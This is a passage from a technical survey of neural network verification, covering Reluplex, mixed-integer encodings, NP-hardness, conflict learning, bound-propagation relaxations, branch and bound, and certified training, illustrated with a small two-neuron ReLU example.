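| only h₁ | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| only h₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | everywhere |

All four minima are positive, so the property y > 0 holds. If any had been zero or negative, the input that produced it would have been a counterexample.

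This procedure is sound and complete, but the number of patterns can double with every extra neuron. Exact verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of them.

### Reluplex

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues ran on the ACAS Xu networks, delays fixing each ReLU as active or inactive for as long as it can. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may lie outside their bounds. At each step, the algorithm moves one variable back within its bounds and adjusts others to keep the equations true. It stops when every variable is within its bounds, or when one is out of bounds and the bounds on the others leave no way to correct it, which proves that no solution exists.

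Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, the sum z it receives and the value h it outputs. At first it lets simplex treat them as unrelated. When h differs from max(0, z), it repairs the pair by changing one of them, even if this temporarily pushes other variables out of bounds.

Reluplex can sometimes answer a question through repairs alone, without splitting the problem into cases. Katz and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes |x|, and ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex sets the output to 0.5, adjusts one neuron and then the input to match, and arrives at the solution x = 0.5.

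When the property is true there is no counterexample to arrive at, and the repairs can go on forever. In the two-neuron example, the solver looks for an input with y ≤ 0, which requires h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. One possible run starts like this:

1. With everything else at 0, y is 2.5, which is too high. Raise h₁ to 2, its maximum, and h₂ to 0.5, so that y = 0.
2. Now h₁ doesn't match its sum z₁, which is still 0. Raise z₁ to 2 by setting x₁ = x₂ = 1. This leaves z₂ at 0.
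3. Now h₂ doesn't match z₂. Raise z₂ to 0.5 by lowering x₂ to 0.5. This lowers z₁ to 1.5, so h₁ is wrong again.
4. Lower h₁ to 1.5. This raises y to 0.5, so raise h₂ to 1, and h₂ is wrong again.

After repairing the same ReLU five times, Reluplex splits on it, trying the active and inactive cases separately. If h₁ is inactive, h₂ can contribute at most 2, so y is at least 0.5 and this case is ruled out. If h₁ is active, a second split on h₂ rules out both remaining cases, so the solver considers three cases instead of four. The reduction is much larger in bigger networks, because each split tightens the bounds on other neurons and often fixes them as active or inactive. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs often fixed the rest.

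Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The best of the five, Gurobi, solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The real safety properties took much longer. Proving φ1 on 41 networks took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and proving φ6 on a single network took 50 hours. These times are now of historical interest because the winner of the 2026 competition resolved its ACAS Xu queries so quickly. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, also uses relaxations to bound the neurons' values.

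### One binary variable per neuron

Another approach hands the whole problem to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each undecided ReLU a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose the sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then these constraints describe the ReLU exactly:

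h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, then h cannot be above or below 0, so h = 0. If a = 1, then h cannot be above or below z, so h = z. In each case, the remaining constraints only ensure that z has the right sign.

The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If solving that program doesn't determine whether the property holds, the solver picks a neuron, fixes its a to 0 and to 1 in separate subproblems, and repeats the process on each.

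Tight values of l and u speed this up in two ways. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable, meaning it stays active or inactive over the whole input set, so it needs no binary variable. For an unstable neuron, tight bounds make the easier problem more accurate. At z = 0, a true ReLU outputs 0, but when a is fractional, the constraints allow h to be as high as −l·u/(u − l). For h₁ in the two-neuron example, the bounds −2 and 2 allow an output of 1, while looser bounds of −10 and 10 would allow 5.

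Computing tight bounds takes time too, so Tjeng and colleagues begin with a quick, rough method and refine a bound only if the neuron's sign is still in doubt. In their tests on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and an l-infinity radius of 0.1, computing the bounds over all valid images, instead of only those in the neighbourhood, increased the average time for the main solving step from 0.08 to 56 seconds per image.

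For this network, they determined for the first time exactly how many test images were vulnerable. The network misclassified 4.38 percent of the images, either as they were or after some change within the radius, and the solver certified all the others. A strong attack algorithm had found failures for only 4.11 percent. For a network with the same layout trained for a radius of 0.4, the exact figure was 49 percent but the attack found only 39 percent, so the attack alone would have made the network look much safer than it was. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still applies the encoding to smaller networks.

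### Why the problem is NP-complete

No known method avoids the explosion of cases for every network, and none is likely to, because deciding whether a property has a counterexample is NP-complete. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in this class, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for every question in NP.

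Katz and colleagues gave a proof in 2017, but it had two gaps, which Sälzer and Lange closed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). One gap concerned the short proof of a "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues had not shown that a counterexample, the obvious choice for this short proof, can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per neuron. A linear program can then quickly check whether any input with that pattern is a counterexample.

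To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, both papers turn a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of "true" and "false" satisfies a formula such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each bracket, or clause, gets a neuron that computes

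ReLU(1 − t)

where t adds up the clause's three terms, counting x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. The result is 0 if at least one term is true and 1 if none is.

The difficulty is that inputs can also be fractions. If every input is 0.5, then t = 1.5 for each clause and all the clauses appear to be satisfied. Katz and colleagues added a few neurons to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange show that these let through everything from 0 to 1. Their own solution uses |x − ½|, which two ReLUs can compute and which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. In their simplest version, a single hidden layer is enough:

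y = (sum of |x − ½| over all variables) − (sum of ReLU(1 − t) over all clauses)

With n variables, y is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "y < n/2 for all inputs" is therefore false exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

The formula above gives a network with 11 hidden neurons and a target of 2. Setting every input to 0.5 now gives y = 0. Making A and C true and B and D false breaks the second clause, so y = 2 − 1 = 1. Making B and C true and A and D false satisfies all three clauses, so y = 2 and this input is a counterexample. A verifier that was fast on every network of this kind could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

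### What hardness means for trained networks

Any complete verifier will be slow on some networks unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof of this uses networks built to encode logic puzzles, so it does not show how hard it is to verify trained networks.

In practice, the difficulty of exact verification depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on network size. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks that each had 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. One had 121 unstable neurons on average and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. For a network with 107,496 ReLUs trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, verification reached the 20-minute limit on only 0.31 percent of images, whereas about 16 percent remained unresolved for an MNIST network with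 500 ReLUs.

The result for the large network is less impressive than it sounds, because the network was trained to be easy to certify and misclassified 73 percent of the unaltered test images.

The size of the input set also affects verification time, because fewer neurons can change state in a smaller neighbourhood. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took six seconds to prove robustness at a radius of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

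Sälzer and Lange prove that exact verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because the number of patterns of active and inactive ReLUs is then bounded by a constant. For a limit of 300 ReLUs, that constant is 2³⁰⁰, so the result does not imply that verification is practical.

### Learning from conflicts

Solvers for logical formulas faced the same explosion of cases decades earlier, and one of their most effective remedies was to learn from dead ends. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, bring this technique to ReLU networks. Their solver, NeuralSAT, gives each neuron a true-or-false variable for "active" and repeats four steps:

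1. Guess the state of one undecided neuron.
2. Use the rules learned so far to work out the states of other neurons.
3. Check, with a linear program and bounds on the network's values, whether a counterexample is still possible. The bounds may settle more neurons.
4. If no counterexample is possible, find out which guesses caused the conflict, record a rule against that combination, and return to the latest guess that matters.

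Suppose NeuralSAT has guessed the states of ten neurons when it reaches a conflict, and the conflict arises because neurons 3 and 7 are both active. From then on, whenever one of them is active, the solver makes the other inactive, whatever the states of the remaining eight. A solver without such rules might reach the same conflict again in hundreds of other branches.

Learned rules also make restarting the search worthwhile. A bad early choice of neurons can trap the search in an unproductive region, so NeuralSAT restarts after, for example, 300 cases or 50 seconds, keeping its rules but trying the neurons in a different order. Duong and colleagues report that learning and restarts together increased the number of problems solved on a difficult benchmark by 53 percent. They argue that Reluplex lost much of this benefit by handling the ReLUs inside its arithmetic solver, where the logical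 part could not learn from them. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a later solver, VeriStable, which adapts the same components to take advantage of stable neurons.

### Reusing work between queries

People often run a verifier on many similar queries about one network. For instance, to find the largest safe radius around an image, they test one radius after another. Most tools start from scratch each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) modifies Marabou to keep learned conflicts for later queries.

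A conflict from one query remains valid for a second query if all of the second query's inputs and forbidden outputs also belong to the first. A verifier can therefore soundly reuse conflicts from a larger radius at a smaller one, but not the reverse.

The two-neuron example shows why. At radius 1, a solver derives the rule that any counterexample must have h₁ active, because otherwise y is at least 0.5. The rule still holds at radius 0.5. But at radius 1.3, the input (1.3, −1.3) gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 2.6 and y = −0.1. A solver that kept the rule would miss this counterexample and could wrongly report that the property holds.

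Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest safe radius around each of 1,000 MNIST images. Reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and increased the number of images solved from 160 to 185, leaving more than 800 unsolved with or without reuse. The gain was larger when the verifier repeatedly cut a difficult input set in half, because everything learned about the whole set also applies to each half. On 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. Those averages exclude another 189 queries that were easy enough to solve without cutting, where reuse could not have helped.

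Incomplete verifiers can also share work between queries, by storing a box of values at a middle layer for which they have already proved that the rest of the network behaves correctly. If a later query's bounds at that layer fit inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) finds that the benefit varies widely between networks. A box that covers many queries must allow for every neuron that is unstable in any of them, and if these neurons differ a lot between queries, the box becomes too loose to prove anything. The paper's tool predicts when boxes will help and uses them only then. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of using boxes.

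### What "complete" leaves out

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time, and verifiers always run with a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, although its users can resolve more cases by waiting longer. It can even do worse than an incomplete verifier on some inputs. On the MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, their solver timed out on 372 images that an incomplete method had certified, although that method had an advantage because the network's training was tailored to it.

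The guarantee also depends on the activation function. All the exact methods above need functions made of finitely many straight pieces, such as ReLU or the maximum of several values. The sigmoid, an older activation function, is a smooth curve:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A linear approximation of a curve is more accurate over shorter intervals, but never exact. Before Reluplex, researchers verified sigmoid networks by replacing each sigmoid with straight pieces and refining the pieces whenever they led to a false counterexample. They could verify networks with at most 20 hidden neurons this way.

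The proofs of completeness assume exact real arithmetic, but Reluplex used rounded floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected its equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

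## Bounding the output: relaxations and branch and bound

An exact verifier works through a network's possible behaviours case by case. Incomplete verifiers avoid most of this work by analysing a relaxation, a simpler problem that allows everything the network can do and some things it can't.

In the two-neuron example, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2 for every input in the square. If we keep only these limits, we also allow h₁ = h₂ = 2. That would require both x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 2, so x₁ would have to be 2, which is outside the square.

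If no behaviour in the relaxation violates the property, no behaviour of the network does either, so a "verified" verdict is sound. A violation in the relaxation may not be a real one, because the relaxation includes behaviours the network doesn't have. Here the relaxation allows h₁ = h₂ = 2, which gives y = −1.5, although the true minimum of y is 0.5. A negative bound therefore leaves the verdict unknown, and the verifier has to tighten the relaxation or split the problem.

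### Intervals

The cheapest relaxation keeps one interval for each neuron and forgets everything else. Researchers call this interval bound propagation, or IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes the rule with the midpoint μ and the radius r of each interval. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The new interval runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the method simply applies it to both ends.

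In the two-neuron example, both inputs have midpoint 0 and radius 1, so both sums z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ have midpoint 0 and radius 2. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, with midpoint 1 and radius 1. The output y has midpoint 0.5 and radius 2, so it lies between −1.5 and 2.5. The upper bound is exact, but the lower bound is too low by 2.

The method loses accuracy because it treats the neurons as independent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with the same two sums, z₁ and z₂. Their total is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but the interval bounds are −4 and 4.

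Such errors multiply from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a more precise verifier across two graphics processors, which forced them to use intervals for some of the intermediate bounds. This changed the final bounds by up to 6 on four-layer networks and by nearly 800 on a six-layer network. The bounds were still sound, but those for the six-layer network were useless.

### Lines above and below a ReLU

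Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. They need a linear description of the ReLU, and only unstable neurons cause difficulty, since a stable one is already linear. Suppose the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A straight line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), lies on or above the graph everywhere in between:

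h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Below the graph, any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do:

h ≥ αz

For both neurons in the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is h ≤ 0.5z + 1.

A zonotope is a set that uses the same slope for both lines. It represents every value in the network as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Let the inputs be x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂. Each ReLU lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 1, so the method adds one new unknown per neuron for its position in that band:

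h₁ = 0.5(e₁ + e₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e₃

h₂ = 0.5(e₁ − e₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e₄

y = 1.5 − e₁ − 0.5e₃ − 0.5e₄

The unknown e₂ has cancelled out, which could not happen with intervals. The lower bound on y improves from −1.5 to −0.5. But the upper bound worsens from 2.5 to 3.5, because the line 0.5z is a poor lower bound for a ReLU when its input is negative.

DeepPoly and CROWN, which LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat as the same analysis, allow the two lines to have different slopes. They start from the output and work backwards, replacing each neuron by whichever line keeps the bound valid. For a lower bound on y, both neurons have negative coefficients, so the upper lines apply:

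y = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

y ≥ 2.5 − (0.5z₁ + 1) − (0.5z₂ + 1)

y ≥ 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5

For an upper bound, the lower lines apply. With slope 0 they give y ≤ 2.5, as good as the interval result.

The last step minimizes a linear function over the input set. If the set is a norm ball of radius ε around x₀ and the function has coefficients c, the minimum is c·x₀ − ε‖c‖₁ for the l-infinity norm and c·x₀ − ε‖c‖₂ for the l2 norm.

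In a deeper network, drawing the lines requires l and u for every neuron. Luna, the tool that LeCates and Wu describe, first runs intervals through the whole network to find the neurons that might be unstable. It then makes a separate backward pass for each layer that contains such neurons, to tighten their bounds. Finally, it makes a backward pass from the output. The second step takes time but is often worthwhile, for the same reasons that tight bounds help a mixed-integer solver.

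### Choosing the slopes

Since every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a sound lower line, a verifier can search for the slopes that give the best final bound. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent on the slopes, keeping the network's weights fixed. It starts from the slopes CROWN would choose and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the bound. The search can stop at any time because every intermediate bound is valid.

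The choice of slope can change the bound a lot. In the example, a slope of 0 for both neurons gives y ≤ 2.5, a slope of 0.5 gives y ≤ 3.5, and a slope of 1 gives y ≤ 4.5. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which verifies neural networks inside feedback systems, describes the optimised bounds as competitive with those from linear programming and efficient to compute on graphics processors.

The lower bound of −0.5 does not move, however. It depends only on the upper lines, which have no adjustable slope.

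### The single-neuron convex barrier

Even a linear program that uses all the available lines at once does no better. For each neuron in the example, the lines give the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ 0.5z + 1, which enclose a triangle. This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph, so no method that relates h only to its own z can have tighter constraints. At the input (1, 0), where both sums are 1, the triangles allow h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, which again gives y = −0.5. The real network gives h₁ = h₂ = 1 and y = 0.5.

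*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this limit applies to a family of verifiers that includes intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly, as well as methods that solve the dual problem, an equivalent maximisation that many fast verifiers use. None of them can give tighter bounds than the linear program with a triangle for every unstable neuron. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier.

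The remaining question was whether existing tools were already close to the barrier or still had room to improve. Salman and colleagues therefore solved the full linear programs, including one for each bound on each hidden neuron. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, some of the results were:

| Training and l-infinity radius | Wrong on unaltered images | Shown to be vulnerable | Not certified: exact solver, one-hour limit | Not certified: best triangle relaxation | Not certified: fast relaxation |
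|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For certification, 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the true share of vulnerable images lies between 16 and 34 percent, but the best possible triangle relaxation can only show that it is below 62 percent. That bound takes much more computation than the fast method's and is only about ten points tighter, which leaves a much larger gap to the true share. For the network trained for certification, the relaxations were within four points of the exact answer, so the barrier matters far less there.

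### Constraints on several neurons

In the two-neuron example, using a separate triangle for each neuron loses accuracy because it allows the sums z₁ and z₂ to take any pair of values in a square from −2 to 2. The pairs that inputs can actually produce satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, a diamond with half the square's area. For example, when one sum is at its maximum of 2, the other must be 0.

A constraint on both neurons can use this information. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, derive one for exactly these two sums:

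2h₁ + 2h₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2

Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, this means h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2. So y is at least 0.5, which is its true minimum, and the verifier proves the property without splitting into cases.

Their method, k-ReLU, finds such constraints automatically. It divides the unstable neurons of a layer into groups of k and computes bounds on sums and differences of their inputs, such as z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. It then describes the group's behaviour in each of the 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and takes the smallest convex set that contains them all. The amount of computation rises steeply with k, so groups are usually small.

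Constraining even small groups of neurons jointly can tighten the bounds a great deal. Singh and colleagues passed an l-infinity ball of radius 0.015 through a network with nine layers of 200 neurons and measured the volume of the box that enclosed the outputs. Compared with single-neuron constraints, constraints on pairs reduced the volume by a factor of about nine million, and constraints on triples by a factor of more than a billion. These factors overstate the improvement because the box has one dimension per output. If there are ten outputs, as is usual for MNIST, a factor of nine million means each side is about five times shorter.

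*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to other activation functions. It certified up to 14 percent more images than earlier tools on ReLU networks, and up to 34 percent more on networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, add joint constraints only for a few neurons where the single-neuron bounds seem to lose the most precision. They select these neurons with the rules verifiers use to choose which neuron to split on. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49 percent more robustness queries on MNIST networks and took 17 percent less time.

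A relaxation can also get past the barrier without joint constraints, because the barrier assumes that each neuron's output is related only to its own sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) instead relates a single neuron's output to all the individual inputs of its layer. In the example, h₁ can't exceed 1 + x₂ because x₁ is at most 1, and h₂ can't exceed 1 − x₂ for the same reason. Adding the two bounds gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 and again y ≥ 0.5.

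### Semidefinite relaxations

A different family of relaxations starts from an exact description of the ReLU that includes a product:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h(h − z) = 0

The last condition says that h equals either 0 or z. Products make the problem hard, so the relaxation replaces each product of two values with an independent variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. A matrix of actual products is always positive semidefinite, which roughly means that no square computed from it is negative. The relaxation keeps this requirement but no longer requires the entries to be actual products. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

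For the two-neuron example, this gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + √2, so y is at least about 0.086. This bound is below the true minimum of 0.5 but is enough to prove the property. The relaxation is tighter than the triangles because it takes the squares of z₁ and z₂ into account. Since z₁² + z₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², the squares add up to at most 4, but they would add up to 8 if z₁ and z₂ could both be 2 at once.

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the product of two non-negative values can't be negative, and uses the same two neurons to show that this shrinks the relaxation further. In tests on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the bound matched the exact answer in 95 percent of queries, while the standard semidefinite relaxation often left a large gap.

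This result is still far from practical use. To save time, Zhang and colleagues solve a smaller but nonconvex problem, where a solver can get stuck at a solution that isn't the true minimum. Its value is then too high to be a valid lower bound, so they check each solution with a second calculation, a semidefinite program as large as the one they were trying to avoid. They also leave open whether the relaxation stays this accurate on larger, trained networks.

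Semidefinite methods are most useful for l2 neighbourhoods, where interval and linear methods are weakest. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around an l2 ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel MNIST image. But according to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), full semidefinite programs are too slow for networks with more than about ten thousand neurons.

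Their earlier method, SDP-CROWN, used the semidefinite relaxation to derive better lines and propagated them as CROWN does. To keep this fast, it enclosed the possible values at each layer in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. A layer's weights usually rotate and stretch the set of values, so this ellipsoid could be much too large. The new version keeps the rotated shape and replaces the computationally demanding matrix condition with a stricter one that is easy to check. It also optimises the slopes of both lines.

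The table gives the percentage of test images that each method certified under l2 changes. The first column of results gives the percentage on which an attack failed, which is an upper bound on certified accuracy.

| Network and l2 radius | Attack failed | α-CROWN | Linear bounds with case splits and cuts | SDP-CROWN (2025) | New version | New version with case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
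| MNIST, trained on adversarial examples, 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5 | 5 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on adversarial examples, 32/255 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |

These are large gains on networks that were not trained to be easy to certify. The new version takes 4 to 25 seconds per image on these three networks, while the linear method with case splits takes more than 100. However, the networks are small by current standards, and on CIFAR-10 there is still a gap of about 14 points between the attack result and the best certified result.

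### Why verifiers still have to split

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that no relaxation that handles one layer at a time can settle every query, however tight it is and however many neurons it considers together.

Their example has two hidden neurons, u₁ and u₂, that can't both be large. Some inputs produce (2, 0) and others (0, 2), but none produces the midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes

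|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

The true minimum of this output is 1. But a convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains every point between them, including (1, 1), where the expression is 0, so no layer-by-layer relaxation can prove a lower bound above 0. Mao and colleagues show that in other networks the error can be arbitrarily large, and that considering any fixed number of layers together does not remove the problem.

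They also identify two ways to recover exact answers. One is to add neurons that tighten the relaxation without changing the network's function. The other is to divide the input set into convex pieces and bound each separately.

Branch and bound takes the second route. A verifier computes a lower bound for the whole problem. If the bound isn't positive, the verifier splits on an unstable neuron, as Reluplex does, and bounds each of the two subproblems. It continues until every remaining subproblem has a positive bound, it finds a counterexample, or it runs out of time. Once a subproblem has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear there and the verifier can solve it exactly, so the procedure is complete.

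With CROWN's lines, the two-neuron example goes like this:

| Subproblem | Lower bound on y | Minimum of the bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | split on h₁ |
| h₁ inactive | 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | verified |
| h₁ active | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 | split on h₂ |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | verified |
| h₁ active, h₂ active | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | verified |

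The first split settles one branch and the second settles the rest, so the search tree has three leaves. Reluplex needs the same three cases here, but branch and bound handles each with a few multiplications instead of running the simplex algorithm.

### How α,β-CROWN searches

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this search with the optimised slopes of α-CROWN and several other techniques. The first, β-CROWN, makes better use of the splits.

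Fixing h₁ as inactive sets its output to zero and restricts the inputs to those with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. A simple linear bound ignores this restriction on the inputs. Suppose the bound in this branch were 1 − x₁ − x₂. Its minimum over the whole square is −1, at (1, 1), which is outside the branch.

β-CROWN excludes such points by adding the term β(x₁ + x₂) to the expression, where β ≥ 0. Inside the branch this term is never positive, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the old one. With β = 1, the x terms cancel and leave the constant 1, which is the true minimum in the branch.

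The verifier improves the β values and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. It doesn't have to call a linear programming solver for each subproblem, so a graphics processor can work on thousands of subproblems at once, but this takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the stored slopes were a greater memory bottleneck during branch and bound than the network's weights.

Cutting planes carry information from one branch to another, much like NeuralSAT's learned rules. With the mixed-integer variables, which are 1 for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones, the rule that no counterexample has neurons 3 and 7 both active becomes

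a₃ + a₇ ≤ 1

BICCOS, an extension of the verifier, derives such inequalities from the search tree and adds them to the problem. An inequality tightens the relaxation even before the search has fixed the state of either neuron, which a learned rule does not do.

The 2025 version of the verifier added clipping of subproblems, as its developers explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A bound that fails on a whole input set usually succeeds on part of it, and the verifier can discard that part.

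In the two-neuron example, the first bound was y ≥ 0.5 − x₁. It already proves the property wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so a counterexample could only lie in the strip from 0.5 to 1. On that strip, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line drops from 0.5z + 1 to 0.8z + 0.4 at the inputs that matter. The new bound is

y ≥ 1.7 − 1.6x₁ ≥ 0.1

So clipping proves the property without splitting on any neuron. In real problems, it usually shortens the search rather than replacing it. Its developers report that it can reduce problem size and running time by more than half for networks that serve as Lyapunov functions, which show that a controlled system settles into a stable state.

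Another way to save time is to skip subproblems that are certain to fail. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, studied α,β-CROWN's search trees on five image classifiers, with tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 subproblems. A split made the bound worse in only 0.1 to 3.4 percent of cases, which can happen because the verifier chooses new slopes for each subproblem.

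The bounds therefore rise fairly steadily along any path through the tree until one becomes positive. Ren and colleagues' tool splits on several neurons at once to jump ahead to where it predicts the first positive bound, then searches backwards or forwards for the exact point. On 500 problems, it reduced the average time by 17 to 30 percent.

### Training networks that are easy to certify

Engineers can change the network instead of improving the verifier. Certified training adjusts the weights so that a relaxation gives good bounds. Interval training, the simplest version, applies the interval rule to the neighbourhood of each training image to find a lower bound on the score difference between the correct class and every other class. It then trains the network as if these lower bounds were its real outputs. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* bounds the differences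 directly, so that terms shared by two scores can cancel before the bounds widen.

A small change to the two-neuron network shows what such training does. Multiply x₂ by a weight w between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − wx₂)

The true minimum of y is 0.5 for every such w, but the interval bound is 0.5 − 2w. At w = 1 this is the −1.5 from before. The bound is positive when w is below 0.25, so intervals can prove the property there, and it is exact at w = 0. Training on the interval bound therefore pushes w towards zero, even though the network's robustness doesn't change. As w shrinks, the network depends less on x₂, so accuracy falls if x₂ helps to tell the classes apart.

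MTL-IBP, a later method, limits this loss by mixing two training objectives:

loss = (1 − κ) × (loss on adversarial examples) + κ × (loss on the interval bounds)

With κ = 1 this is pure interval training. A small κ constrains the weights less and usually allows better ordinary accuracy, but interval bounds on the resulting network are often too loose to certify it, so its users verify it afterwards with branch and bound. Training and verification don't need the same relaxation, because training only has to produce a network that the final verifier can certify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* notes that all recent leading methods of certified training are based on intervals.

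The accuracy lost by training for certification depends heavily on the radius. Salman and colleagues' smaller MNIST network misclassified 2.05 percent of unaltered test images after ordinary training. After training for certification with a linear relaxation, it misclassified 4.09 percent at a radius of 0.1, 15.72 percent at 0.2, 39.22 percent at 0.3 and 67.97 percent at 0.4. These figures come from a small network and a 2018 method, and Salman and colleagues point out that carefully tuned interval training had already produced better certified accuracy.

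The 2026 results of Chiu and colleagues suggest a milder trade-off at small l2 radii. They include CIFAR-10 networks whose training limited how fast the scores can change. For the largest of these, an attack of radius 8/255 failed on 72.5 percent of images and the verifier certified 70.5 percent, compared with 75.5 and 61.5 percent for the ordinarily trained network in the table above. The comparison is only rough because the two networks also have different structures.

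### How far intervals can go

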